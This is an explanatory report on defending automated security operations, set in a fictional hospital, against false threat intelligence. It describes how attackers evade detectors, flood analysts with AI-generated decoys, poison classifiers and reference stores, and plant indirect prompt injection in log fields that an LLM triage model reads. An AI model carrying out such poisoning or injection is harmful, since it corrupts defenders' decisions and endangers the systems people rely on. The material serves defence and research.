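# Defending automated cyber security against AI-generated threat intelligence and deceptive inputs

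## How an automated defence turns outside data into action

Automated cyber defence uses software to detect attacks on an organisation's computers and act against them without waiting for a person. The software uses records of activity on the organisation's own machines, such as logins, program starts and internet connections. It also uses threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their methods and their infrastructure that security companies, public agencies and volunteers publish to help others recognise attacks they have not yet seen. Outsiders write much of the text in both sources. For example, an attacker chooses the name of a file attached to an email, and anyone can publish a blog post about a new ransomware group. Language models have made such text easy to produce, while more and more defences act on it before a person has looked at it.

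As an example, a fictional hospital group has 5,000 computers across several sites, including ward workstations, laboratory machines, office laptops and the servers that hold patient records. Its small security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches these systems and responds to attacks, depends on a few kinds of tool. An endpoint agent on every computer records programs, files and network connections, and can carry out orders such as cutting the computer off from the network. A log store, which vendors sell as a SIEM, combines those records with others from mail servers, firewalls and login systems, and runs detection rules over them. A response playbook is a fixed sequence of steps that software runs when an alert meets set conditions. A threat intelligence platform takes in material from outside and passes it to the other tools. OASIS's *STIX 2.1 Interoperability Test Document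 Version 1.0* lists the SIEM, the intelligence platform, the detection system and the mitigation system as separate roles that products can play when they exchange intelligence.

### From a published report to a blocklist

A security company might publish a report on a ransomware group that names a domain from which the group controls infected machines. The domain is an indicator, a concrete sign of an attack that software can match. Internet addresses and file fingerprints are also indicators. Few hospitals have staff to read such reports all day, so software reads them. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) combines the designs of earlier systems into a five-stage pipeline. The first stage collects text from social media, blogs, vendor reports and vulnerability databases. In the second, trained models pick out the texts that concern security and extract names,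 addresses and methods from them. A monitoring stage then shows the results on a dashboard for an analyst to validate, a scoring stage ranks them by severity and urgency, and in the last stage the organisation acts on them.

Open sources are worth this trouble because they can reveal flaws before official sources do. Shafee and colleagues cite work that found tweets about a flaw up to 148 days before the US National Vulnerability Database disclosed it.

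The extracted domain then has to reach other systems. Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX) is a common language for sharing such data. *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025), a revision by OASIS, the standards body that maintains STIX, describes it as a graph. Some nodes hold observed facts, such as a domain name or a file, and others hold judgements that an analyst would make, such as an indicator, a threat actor or a whole report. Relationships connect the nodes, so a program can trace a domain to the group behind it. OASIS's intended uses for the format include automated detection and response.

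The companion protocol, Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information (TAXII), moves the objects from one organisation to another. According to OASIS's *Introduction to TAXII*, it runs over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that websites use, and clients request what they want from the collections a server offers. The hospital's platform might send a request every few minutes. A regularly updated stream of this kind is called a feed. Many sharing communities use MISP, an open-source platform that can also import and export STIX. Members post events on it, each a bundle of indicators with some context.

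The domain from the report is on the hospital's blocklist within minutes. An attacker could have written that report or a forum post its author relied on, or could have uploaded a doctored file to one of the shared services where researchers collect malware. Shafee and colleagues describe a simpler deception that happens repeatedly: criminals announce a large data breach that never took place, or repackage an old one, and the claim reaches the press and some feeds before anyone verifies it. They add that few cases of an attacker deliberately corrupting an intelligence platform have been publicly confirmed, though victims seldom disclose them.

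### From an opened attachment to an isolated computer

On the same day, a clerk in the hospital's finance office opens an attachment. A learned sensor, meaning a detector that has learned from data how to tell malicious from benign, rates the file as low risk. The file starts a script that contacts the domain on the blocklist. The endpoint agent records both steps, the log store matches the domain to the indicator, and an alert appears.

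The next step is triage, the decision whether to close an alert or send it to an analyst. In a growing number of SOCs, a language model first reads the alert, the surrounding log lines and the original report, then drafts a verdict. If the verdict and the score pass a threshold, a playbook starts containment, which is any action that limits an attack. Here it isolates the clerk's computer and blocks the domain for everyone. Isolating an office laptop inconveniences a clerk, but isolating a machine that displays scans in an operating theatre could do far more harm, so the playbook's conditions have to distinguish between the two.

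The triage model receives data from the hospital's log store as evidence, but much of that data originates outside the hospital. The attacker wrote the email, the file and the file's name, registered the domain, and chose the commands that the script ran. Even a failed login lets a stranger add text to the logs through the user name field, and a browser sends an identification string that its user can set to anything.

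After an analyst confirms the alert, the file goes into the next training set with the label "malicious". Shafee and colleagues describe systems that retrain on such feedback from the SOC. The hospital can also tell others about the event. OASIS's *Sighting of an Indicator* gives an example in which one company shares a malicious web address, and a second company later sees the address on its own systems and publishes a "sighting" of it. A sighting confirms only that the address turned up again, not that the first company was right to call it malicious, so an indicator that wrongly names a popular website would collect sightings quickly.

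### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the hospital's detectors score one million events a day, about 200 per computer, and ten of those events are malicious. If the detectors catch all ten and raise a false alert on 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless events, they produce about 1,000 false alerts a day. Just under 1% of the roughly 1,010 alerts are then real.

In general, with M malicious and B harmless events, a detection rate d and a false-positive rate f, the share of alerts that are real is Md / (Md + Bf). B is so much larger than M that f dominates the result:

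| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1 in 2 |

The detection rate affects this share much less. If the detectors missed three of the ten attacks, the share would fall only from 1% to 0.7%, although the three missed attacks might matter a great deal to the hospital.

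The argument goes back to Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, who imagined a site with a few dozen workstations, a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. Even with perfect detection, the false-alarm rate had to be as low as one in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, about 2% were real, and Axelsson expected that the person on duty would by then have learned to ignore the alarm altogether. These inputs were assumptions, like the hospital's, and Axelsson called for measurements to replace them. The calculation also treats each event separately, although traces of the same intrusion can corroborate one another. Still, the gap between ten and a thousand is wide enough to allow for a good deal of error in the inputs.

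At five minutes each, 1,010 alerts a day would take about 84 hours of work, enough to occupy more than ten analysts full time. This workload is the practical reason for automating triage. Automation also means that software closes most alerts without human review, which gives attackers a reason to study how the software classifies them.

### Where each attack enters

The usual vocabulary for attacks on trained models comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy compiled for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It classifies attacks by the type of system (predictive or generative), the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker knows and can control. The goals are to break a system's availability, to violate its integrity so that it produces the results the attacker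 wants, or to extract private information. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds misuse, which means getting round the owner's restrictions. Attacks on availability and integrity matter most for the hospital's chain of tools.

Evasion means shaping an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. It happens after deployment, at the detection stage, and the attacker needs to control only the input. The clerk's attachment was an example if its author had altered the file until sensors scored it as harmless. Shafee and colleagues study the opposite direction, in which a harmless text is misclassified as security news. Evasion need not be sophisticated. Vassilev and colleagues report that among 4,600 samples a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial ones, made by methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

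Flooding means sending so many plausible false inputs that real threats are lost among them. The inputs enter at collection and do their damage at triage. Flooding appeals to attackers because of the base rates. An ordinary harmless event has a one in a thousand chance of raising an alert, but an event built to look suspicious may raise one nearly every time, so a thousand decoys would add as many false alerts as another million ordinary events. The share of real alerts at the hospital would fall from one in a hundred to one in two hundred. The NIST taxonomy has no class called flooding. The closest is availability breakdown, an attack that keeps others from timely and reliable use of a system, but the forms that Vassilev and colleagues describe degrade or slow the model itself, whereas a flood can exhaust the analysts while every model works normally.

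Poisoning means placing false material in the data that a system trains on or looks things up in. It enters through the feedback loop and shared collections of samples. Vassilev and colleagues cite an incident on the malware-scanning service VirusTotal from MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI. Someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a popular sharing platform, which caused that family to be misclassified. Spammers sent Gmail millions of messages for a similar purpose. Both services kept updating their models on newly received material, as the hospital's sensor does. The taxonomy discusses poisoning of a knowledge base that a language model looks things up in under prompt injection, because the model reads the planted document at the moment of use.

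Prompt injection is text in a language model's input data that changes what the model does. It can enter wherever a model reads data, which in the hospital is mainly in triage. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data, and compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs commands typed into a web form. They call prompt injection indirect when it comes from a third party who controls only a document or web page that the model will read. Controlling a log field is enough for an indirect attack, and some malware already carries text addressed to AI tools.

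One of these attacks can lead to another. Shafee and colleagues describe how fake posts that evade the text classifier flood the dashboard when there are enough of them, and any that tired analysts confirm end up in the training data. They rate the capability an attacker needs as low for evasion, medium for flooding and high for poisoning, because poisoning takes persistence and texts varied enough to get past people as well as models.

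### Untrue claims and misleading data

A post might falsely claim that a ransomware group runs the website of the hospital's laboratory supplier. The extraction software finds the domain correctly, the STIX object is well formed, TAXII delivers it intact, and the firewall blocks the listed domain. Every component has worked correctly, but the laboratory can no longer place orders. The post is false intelligence, an untrue claim about the world. The disguised attachment is an adversarial input, which is data shaped to make a model err. An expert with enough time could find out what the attachment does by examining the file, but studying the post would not establish who runs the supplier's website, because that depends on facts outside the text.

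Ordinary security controls are little help with the false post. "Integrity means not altered. It has never meant true," the retired US Air Force general Mary O'Brien told security executives in a 2026 talk reported by SC Media. Her example was an invented opinion poll that would pass every integrity check on a well-secured server. A false indicator that arrives over HTTPS from an authenticated partner would also pass.

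Shafee and colleagues call both kinds fake text, but their examples show the difference. One takes a genuine flaw in server software and adds that an exploit is circulating and no patch exists. A classifier that files this under security news labels the topic correctly, but the reader is still misinformed. Another describes a routine system upgrade in the layout of a vulnerability notice, with an official-looking number and a score out of ten, and the classifier gets the topic wrong.

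AI makes both easier, though not equally. A convincing false report used to require someone who knew the field. Neupane, Fernandez and colleagues (2023) list misinformation and evasion as separate strategies in *Impacts and Risk of Generative AI Technology on Cyber Defense*, and they had already noted that language models reduce the manual labour in an attack. Shafee and colleagues produced imitation texts using only a public chatbot with no extra training. A classifier built to recognise security tweets accepted 97% of them, and ChatGPT-4o, used as a classifier, accepted 75%. The researchers had refined their instructions against the specialised classifier and asked three analysts to remove weak examples, so an attacker without access to the classifier should expect lower rates. Writing a false claim now takes almost no effort, and generated reports have misled experts too. The attacker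 still has to work to get the claim into a source that the hospital's platform reads and trusts.

An evasive file is harder to make than an evasive paragraph because it must still run and do its harm after every change. Vassilev and colleagues note that methods developed for images often produce impossible results when researchers apply them to network traffic or programs. AI can do much of the work of producing variants, but the attacker also needs a way to learn which variants pass. If the attacker can query the model, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Refusing to answer outsiders makes evasion harder but doesn't prevent it. Researchers evaded Proofpoint's email protection by training their own shadow model and using what they learned from it against the real one.

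## Checking threat intelligence before the system uses it

Suppose the hospital's platform receives a report claiming that a software supplier's update server is malicious. The server distributes updates for the program the wards use to order medication. If the claim is true, attackers may already be sending malware to the hospital through a channel its computers trust. If it is false and the firewall blocks the server, the ward software stops receiving security fixes, which may be what the report's author wanted.

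Before any other tool uses such a claim, the platform can verify who sent it, compare the indicator with lists of things known to be benign, look for independent corroboration and search the hospital's own records. It can then give the indicator a confidence score, an expiry date and a permitted use (informing analysts, raising alerts or blocking). None of these steps depends on how convincing the report sounds, because experts have done badly when they had only the text to go on.

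### Why reading the report is not enough

In 2021, researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County trained GPT-2, a very small language model by today's standards, on security news, vulnerability records and technical reports about attack groups. They then gave the model the first sentence of each of 56 genuine texts and let it write the rest. One generated text described APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored group, as a Russian group based in Moscow. Ten security professionals with an average of 15 years' experience then each labelled 28 genuine and 28 generated texts as true or fake.

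The professionals accepted 220 of the 280 generated texts as true (79%), but only 206 of the 280 genuine ones (74%). They labeled 266 of the 560 texts correctly, which is 47.5% and slightly worse than guessing. (The paper also reports an accuracy of 36.8%, which contradicts its own table.) The participants were not allowed to look anything up, so the result applies only to judging a text by reading it. An analyst with a search engine could have checked in a minute where APT41 comes from.

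The generated texts that the professionals caught contained more language errors than those they missed. They usually accepted well-written sentences, even when the products and attack methods in them were unrelated. Current models rarely make language errors, so this clue is now rarely available.

The same researchers also tested a program that reads text and builds a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. They gave it a generated text about the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in a software company's updates. The text contained a nonsensical passage about a user clicking an icon to connect to a service. The program extracted "clicks an icon" and "connect the service page" as attack methods and linked both to SolarWinds. When the researchers queried the graph for the methods used in that attack, it returned four, with nothing to distinguish the two invented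 ones from the two genuine ones. The researchers demonstrated this with a single text on their own machines and did not measure how often such an attack would succeed.

Detecting machine-written text does not establish whether threat intelligence is true. *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset for detection research, built by training a newer language model to write false intelligence. Human annotators could not tell the model's output from genuine intelligence, whether or not they had a background in computer science. The researchers also ran existing misinformation detectors on the dataset to give later work a baseline. But the false examples are the generated ones, as they were in 2021, so a detector can score well by recognising one generator's writing patterns without learning to tell true intelligence from false.

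Knowing whether a person or a model wrote a report doesn't establish whether it is true, because a criminal can write a false report by hand and an honest analyst can use a model to write up real evidence. *From Sandbox to Enforcement* (Kekatos, Curcă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a model to write up real evidence. It runs malware in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what a program does, and a language model then summarises the recorded evidence. The model has to cite evidence for each statement. Of 437 statements about 35 malware samples, 121 cited evidence that existed. Another 263 cited nothing, and the system showed them to the analyst marked as unsupported. The remaining 53 cited evidence that did not exist, and the system deleted them. A detector of machine writing would have rejected all 437. The citation check is more selective, but it confirms only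 that the evidence exists, so a person still has to judge whether it supports the statement.

Checking a report's content against other documents comes closer to testing whether the report is true. *LRCTI* (2025) describes a system that retrieves passages from a collection of threat intelligence and reasons in several steps about whether they support a claim. This should work well for a claim about APT41's nationality, which many documents record. It is much less useful for a claim made this morning about an update server, because the system may find only copies of that claim.

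### Who sent the claim

A digital signature, or an authenticated connection to a sharing partner, stops a stranger from posing as the partner, but not an intruder who has taken over the partner's account. It also verifies only who sent a claim, so a false blog post that an honest partner forwards will pass. The platform therefore also needs to record the original author, which is often difficult. Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, note that services that combine reports from many contributors can lose the record of how the data was collected.

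Blog posts and forum threads usually carry no signature, and researchers have tried to estimate their credibility from other signs. Khurana, Mittal and Joshi (2018), in *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems*, did this for posts on Reddit's security forums. Graduate students used vulnerability databases and news sites to help them label 2,000 posts as credible or not, and the researchers kept the 1,206 on which the students agreed well enough. A classifier combined the security terms in each post with facts about the post and its author's account. The researchers also computed a reputation score from the post's distance to the average credible post, c, and to the average non-credible post, n. The score is n / (c + n), so it approaches 1 as a post becomes more like the credible ones.

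The classifier was right 71.5% of the time on a balanced set. Its published error rates imply that it passed 67 of 255 non-credible posts and rejected 77 of 251 credible ones. That might help an analyst decide what to read first, but it is far too inaccurate to decide automatically which posts a firewall should act on. The best signs of credibility were a long post, a link to a reputable site and an account with a history of popular contributions, all of which a patient attacker can produce.

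*AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead scores a document by how it relates to others. It adapts PageRank, the algorithm Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. Threat reports seldom cite one another formally, so a language model estimates how far a later document continues the discussion in an earlier one, and the software treats that as a citation. Each document's authority is a small base score plus 85% of the authority passed on by documents that cite it. Each citing document divides its authority among everything it cites. The method also gives credit for an author's earlier work and gradually lowers the scores of old documents. When an analyst asks a question, the system finds twice as many passages as it needs and keeps the half with the most authority.

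The tests on security material were small, with about 300 excerpts, five questions and ten planted passages per question. The language model answered four questions correctly and declined to answer the fifth, for which it had retrieved only planted passages. Jia and colleagues also tested a false report, of the kind an attacker might publish in advance, that declared a newly registered domain harmless and advised defenders to suppress alerts about it. Without the authority score, the model called the domain benign. With the score, it answered that it did not know. A hospital should take that case seriously, because a false all-clear can do as much damage as a false alarm and is less likely to raise suspicion.

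The method also gives a low score to an honest first report from an unknown researcher, a drawback that Jia and colleagues acknowledge but did not measure. They assumed an attacker who does not know about the scoring. An attacker who did know could set up a group of sites that support each other's claims, much as spammers did to manipulate search engines. In the update server case, the hospital should give a report from an unfamiliar blog little weight at first, but it cannot dismiss the report just because the blog is unfamiliar.

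### Lists of things known to be benign

The platform should compare every new blocklist entry against a list of indicators that would do serious harm if blocked, including the addresses of major websites, standard operating system files and the services the hospital depends on.

Li and colleagues measured how often threat intelligence feeds list legitimate addresses and files. They collected 47 feeds of internet addresses and 8 of file fingerprints, some free and some paid, mostly between December 2017 and July 2018. For comparison, they looked up the addresses of 12,009 domains that had stayed among the 25,000 most popular throughout the period. Of the 47 address feeds, 21 listed at least one of those addresses, including some belonging to GitHub, Dropbox and Bing. The malware section of one paid service listed 3,489 addresses belonging to content delivery networks, companies that serve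 many unrelated websites from shared machines. Twelve feeds contained reserved addresses, which can never appear on the public internet. The file feeds were cleaner, with less than 1% of their entries matching known software, though the matches included Microsoft Office and the Windows calculator.

Such an entry can record a real observation, since malware does download files from GitHub, but blocking GitHub would still be a mistake.

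Extraction software adds its own errors, since a report on an attack may also mention legitimate sites, which the software can mistake for malicious ones. *Proactively Detecting Threats* (2026) tested two Gemini models, both now several generations old, on indicators from published security reports. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite marked 16 of 52 benign indicators as malicious, and Gemini 1.5 Pro marked 11. Together they missed only 5 of the 251 malicious ones. Newer models may do better, but comparing indicators with a list of known legitimate sites takes almost no computing time and catches this kind of error whichever model made it.

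A general list of popular websites will not include the server that updates a hospital's medication software, so the hospital has to add its own suppliers. It also has to decide how the platform handles claims against listed services. If the platform deletes them all, it will also delete the warning when a supplier really is compromised, as SolarWinds was. The platform should not block a listed service automatically, but should send the claim to an analyst with the results of the remaining checks.

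### What a second source is worth

Suppose the analyst considers it equally likely, before reading any report, that the update server is malicious or harmless. Suppose also that a source is four times as likely to make such a claim when it is true as when it is false. Statisticians call this number a likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds:

odds after the reports = odds before × ratio of the first report × ratio of the second report

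If a source is four times as likely to publish a claim when it is true as when it is false, one report raises even odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A second, independent report with the same ratio raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the second source copied the first, the probability stays at 80%, because that source would have published the claim whether or not it was true.

Even occasional copying between sources makes a second report much weaker evidence. Suppose each source, working independently, would report 40% of true claims of this kind and 10% of false ones, which gives the ratio of 4. Suppose also that half of the time, the second source repeats the first without checking. After the first source reports a claim, the second will also report it in 70% of cases if it is true and 55% if it is false. The second report's ratio therefore falls from 4 to about 1.3, and the probability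 that the claim is true reaches only 84%.

Even odds are also a high starting estimate for a server that the hospital has used safely for years. The right-hand column shows the result of the same evidence when the analyst starts from a 1 in 100 chance.

| Evidence | Starting from even odds | Starting from 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 80% | 4% |
| Two reports, the second copied | 80% | 4% |
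| Two reports, the second copied half the time | 84% | 5% |
| Two independent reports | 94% | 14% |

These ratios are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for most real sources. They also describe ordinary mistakes, so they don't apply if an attacker can place a claim in both sources at will. In that case, the two reports together provide hardly any evidence for the claim.

### How often feeds agree

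In practice, a second source is usually missing. Li and colleagues found that 73% of the addresses in feeds about network scanning appeared in only one feed of that category. The figure was 88% for password-guessing attacks and over 97% for the other four categories, which included malware and botnets. Data from two years earlier showed much the same pattern.

Even expensive threat intelligence feeds overlap very little. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading commercial vendors, in a market where subscriptions cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both vendors said they tracked the same 22 attack groups, yet on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators for those groups appeared in both feeds, depending on the type of indicator. When an indicator did appear in both, one vendor's customers typically received it more than a month after the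 other's. Less than 1% of the vendors' indicators appeared in any of four open feeds.

*TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that collects indicators from social media in several languages. Over 31 days, each of six public feeds lacked between 83.0% and 99.6% of the indicators the system compared with it. The system found 18.7% of the 1,126 overlapping indicators before the feeds did.

One reason for the low overlap is that each feed covers very little of the activity it tracks. Li and colleagues compared the scanning feeds with a network telescope, a block of some 16 million mostly unused internet addresses where almost any incoming traffic is suspicious. The telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses in three months, and all the scanning feeds together contained 1.7% of them. Two feeds with such narrow coverage can both be accurate and still rarely list the same address. The lack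 of a second source is therefore weak evidence that a claim is false.

Low overlap does not make a feed worthless either. If anything, Bouwman and colleagues' figures suggest that paid feeds would add a lot of coverage, since nearly every indicator from one vendor would be new to a customer of the other. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) takes the same figures as a sign that paid feeds would add little. *Helping hands* (2022), a study of a volunteer community that shared threat data during the COVID-19 pandemic, shows why new indicators matter. The community was most useful on domains related to COVID-19, where hardly anyone else could confirm its findings. Existing abuse-detection services already covered 58.4% of the domains on its whole blocklist, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19.

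### When agreement is an illusion

When two feeds agree, one may have copied the other. Li and colleagues found that 93% of the addresses in one small feed about password guessing also appeared in a much larger one. They suspected that the larger feed had copied the smaller one, but the larger feed had reported 88% of the shared addresses first. The timing did not show whether either feed had copied the other or both had seen the same attackers. According to Bouwman and colleagues, commercial reports also often draw on the work of independent researchers, and some include screenshots of the tweets that first described an attack. A hospital that reads both the tweet and the report may count one source as two.

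Antivirus verdicts can mislead in the same way, as the VirusTotal incident in NIST's taxonomy shows. The original account, credited to Christiaan Beek of the security company McAfee, is in an early catalogue of attacks on machine learning kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. The many similar ransomware samples had the same text strings, the same compile time and code that was 74% to 98% similar. Someone had used a tool to produce mutated copies of a single original. Most of the copies would not run, but several antivirus vendors began to classify them as the ransomware.

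A hospital that counted those vendors as independent sources would have been badly misled, because they were all reacting to one person's uploads. The records of the incident have the same problem on a smaller scale. MITRE's entry lists no published source, and the account in AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, credits McAfee and repeats much of MITRE's wording, so the two records amount to one source. Neither describes any harm to a customer.

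Lan, Demetrio and colleagues have since shown that an attacker can do something similar to legitimate software by adding small patterns that cause antivirus engines to label harmless files malicious. If ten engines react to the same pattern, their detections give the hospital only one piece of evidence.

The platform should therefore count separate observations. For the update server, it would check whether each report is based on a captured file, a record of network traffic, or only another report. If a news site and a partner organisation both trace their warning to the same blog post, the analyst's situation still matches the first row of the table.

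### The hospital's own records

The next check is whether the indicator appears in the hospital's own logs. A huge number of indicators have no connection to the hospital, and it can keep these in the background until one shows up in the logs. A match is also evidence that an outsider would find harder to arrange than a second blog post.

Like a sighting, a match does not confirm the claim. The hospital's computers contact the update server every day, so its address will be in the logs. The most damaging false claims would be about services the hospital uses, and every one of them will produce a match. Stronger evidence would be a change in behaviour, such as the ward software starting unfamiliar programs after its latest update, or an update arriving without the supplier's usual signature.

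A lack of such evidence is only mildly reassuring, because the malicious update may not have arrived yet, or the endpoint agent may not record the behaviour that would reveal it.

### Confidence scores

The platform now has to share what it has learned in a form other tools can use. STIX provides an optional confidence number for this, and platforms such as MISP record sightings and lower an indicator's score as it ages. However, a number may not show how it was reached. If every repetition adds a few points, a widely copied rumour will eventually score higher than a careful report that nobody repeated.

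Kekatos and colleagues instead use a rule with three levels. Their system starts from what malware did in the sandbox. An item is "corroborated" if at least one source other than the sandbox also reports it. Without a second source, it is "attested" if it describes behaviour, such as a technique for stealing passwords, or if the sandbox directly recorded the malicious action. Everything else, such as an address that the malware only contacted, is "observed". An analyst can immediately see why an item has its level, and the system recalculates the level as evidence accumulates.

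A language model's confidence score is a poor substitute for checking threat intelligence. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral on 350 threat reports and found that their answers varied between attempts and that their stated confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) found that models' conclusions became unstable when sources conflicted, which is when an analyst most needs a dependable score. Those models are more than a year old and later ones are much more capable, but a hospital would still want to test a model's scores against confirmed cases before relying on them.

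### Expiry dates

An internet address that sends malware today may belong to an innocent business next month, so a block on it needs an end date. A block on a file fingerprint doesn't need one, because the fingerprint identifies fixed contents that will be just as malicious in five years.

The feeds that Li and colleagues studied had no common policy on when to remove entries. One kept addresses for 90 days and another for 30. In a feed about the Zeus banking malware, over 70% of entries lasted less than six days, while in another malware feed over 99% remained for the whole study period of nearly eight months. Many feeds publish new indicators but never withdraw them, so subscribers have to decide when they expire.

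If the hospital's expiry periods are too long, it will block innocent new owners of an address, but if they are too short, it will stop blocking attackers who come back or never left. In three of the malware feeds, more than 40% of the addresses had already been in the same feed two years earlier. A sensible compromise is a short default period that the hospital extends only after a new observation. Repeated data shouldn't count as a new observation. One feed in the study republished all of its old data at the end of every month, and a platform that extended the period each time would never have let those entries expire.

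An expiry date limits how long a mistake lasts but doesn't prevent it. A false block on the medication software's update server could cause damage within a day.

### Inform, alert or block

The last step is to decide what the system may do with the indicator. It might only show the indicator to analysts who search for it, or it might alert an analyst or block what the hospital's computers can reach. Without such a limit, systems tend to treat every indicator the same way. Three of the 14 professionals whom Bouwman and colleagues interviewed made no distinction between paid and open sources in their detection systems.

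Kekatos and colleagues use their three levels to decide how the system may use each item. Only corroborated items may lead to automatic action, while attested items go to an analyst and observed items serve as background. In their test on 35 malware samples, 48 of 489 items, or just under 10%, qualified for automatic action. That figure overstates independent confirmation, because 34 of the 48 were file fingerprints that the system had looked up in MalwareBazaar, the public collection from which the researchers had taken the samples. The other 14 were independently confirmed by a separate feed of network indicators. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a poisoned entry in an open feed could still raise a harmless item to a higher level, and they did not connect the system to a working blocklist.

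Using a feed at the alert level can also waste analysts' time. The head of one SOC told Bouwman and colleagues that a commercial source had negative value because its alerts were mostly false and took so much time to investigate. The hospital could reasonably keep an untested feed at the inform level for some weeks and count how many of its indicators would have raised false alerts.

The platform should not add the update server to the blocklist because of one blog post and a news story that repeats it. With a starting chance of 1 in 100, the claim is about 4% likely to be true, which is too low for a block but far too high to ignore when the wards depend on the software. The platform can raise an alert, and an analyst can call the supplier on a number the hospital already has, not one printed in the report. Meanwhile, the endpoint agents can monitor for unusual behaviour after updates. If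 the same two reports had named a domain registered last week that no hospital computer had ever contacted, blocking it for a few days would do almost no harm, even if the reports were wrong. How much the software may do without a person's approval therefore depends on both the evidence and the harm a mistaken block would do.

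## Protecting training data and reference stores from false material

Suppose the analyst marks the warning about the supplier's update server as confirmed without phoning the supplier. Any block on the server ends on its expiry date, but the mistake can last much longer. The supplier's update files enter the learned sensor's next training set labelled "malicious", and the sensor starts to flag similar files. The warning also goes into a reference store, a collection of past reports and cases that the triage model searches. Months later, an alert mentions the server, and the model retrieves the warning and recommends isolating every computer that contacted the server.

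Poisoned reference stores and poisoned training data need different repairs. A false report in a reference store affects only the answers for which the model retrieves it, and deleting the report ends the effect. Deleting a false label from training data doesn't change the sensor until it is retrained, because the sensor has already learned from the label.

### Seven rounds of retraining on false texts

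Shafee and colleagues measured the effect of retraining a classifier on texts that had already fooled it. They used 31,281 tweets from 2016 to 2018, of which 11,074 were about security, and a neural network that two of them had helped build to identify security tweets. ChatGPT-4o rewrote each of the 11,074 so that it still looked like a security warning but was no longer about security. Three analysts discarded 1,340 rewrites that did not resemble security news. The classifier accepted 9,402 of the remaining 9,734 (97%) as security-related.

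The researchers also give a figure of 85% for this test, which divides the same 9,402 texts by the original 11,074 and so counts every discarded text as a failure. The 97% applies to an attacker who removes weak texts before posting, and 85% is a minimum for one who posts everything.

GPT-5-mini rejected more of the final texts than GPT-4o but still accepted most of them. The last column shows results from a second test on excerpts from longer threat reports published between 2020 and 2024.

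| Classifier | Tweets, first attempt | Tweets, final texts | Report excerpts, final texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised network | 87% | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 75% | 81% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 68% | 74% |

Newer models may well reject more of them. The analysts' verdicts also need careful interpretation, because the analysts knew that every text was fake, could not look anything up, and judged only whether it resembled security news. The researchers then used those verdicts to stand in for a SOC analyst confirming an alert. For the retraining experiment, they assumed that all 9,402 texts would be confirmed, but nobody measured how many a working analyst with a search engine would have confirmed.

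To test flooding, Shafee and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each of the 11,074 genuine security tweets ten times. The classifier accepted 97,865 of the 110,740 paraphrases (88%), so a dashboard that showed the original tweets would receive an average of almost nine extra versions of each. The classifier also accepted 82% of 23,547 texts in which a program had swapped names, products or types of attack. A better classifier would not help, because a paraphrased security warning is still about security. The researchers counted what reached the dashboard and did not study how analysts coped with it.

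They then added the 9,402 accepted texts to the training data in seven rounds, labelled "security-related", and retrained the classifier each time. They tracked its F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R). Precision is the share of accepted texts that really concern security, and recall is the share of genuine security texts that the classifier accepts.

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls sharply if either precision or recall is low. After the last round, precision was 0.69 and recall was 0.49, meaning the classifier missed about half of the genuine warnings. This gives an F1 of 0.57.

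| False texts added so far | Share of "security" labels that are false | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 1,500 | 12% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 4,500 | 29% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 6,000 | 35% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 7,242 | 40% | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 8,734 | 44% | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 9,402 | 46% | 0.49 | 0.57 |

The second column follows from the size of the dataset. F1 was still just above 0.90 after 4,500 injections, when more than a quarter of the "security" labels were false. A hospital that waited for F1 to fall would discover the false labels very late.

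The exact numbers deserve some caution. The starting value of 0.93 already reflects the effect of 500 false texts, and the researchers give no score for a clean model to compare it with. The error counts for the fifth round do not match the recall given for that round. The other counts suggest that the test used all 11,074 genuine tweets, and the classifier had apparently trained on them too. Its scores on unfamiliar tweets could therefore have been lower in every round. A purchased classifier trained on a vendor's curated data would also be much harder to poison this way.

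### Poisoning that barely changes the score

To make a sensor misjudge one particular file, an attacker needs far less false data. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) exploited the common practice of labelling training files with antivirus engines' verdicts. A small change to a file can reverse those verdicts while leaving the file almost unchanged to a learned sensor. When the sensor trains on altered copies with the wrong label, it learns to misclassify the unaltered original.

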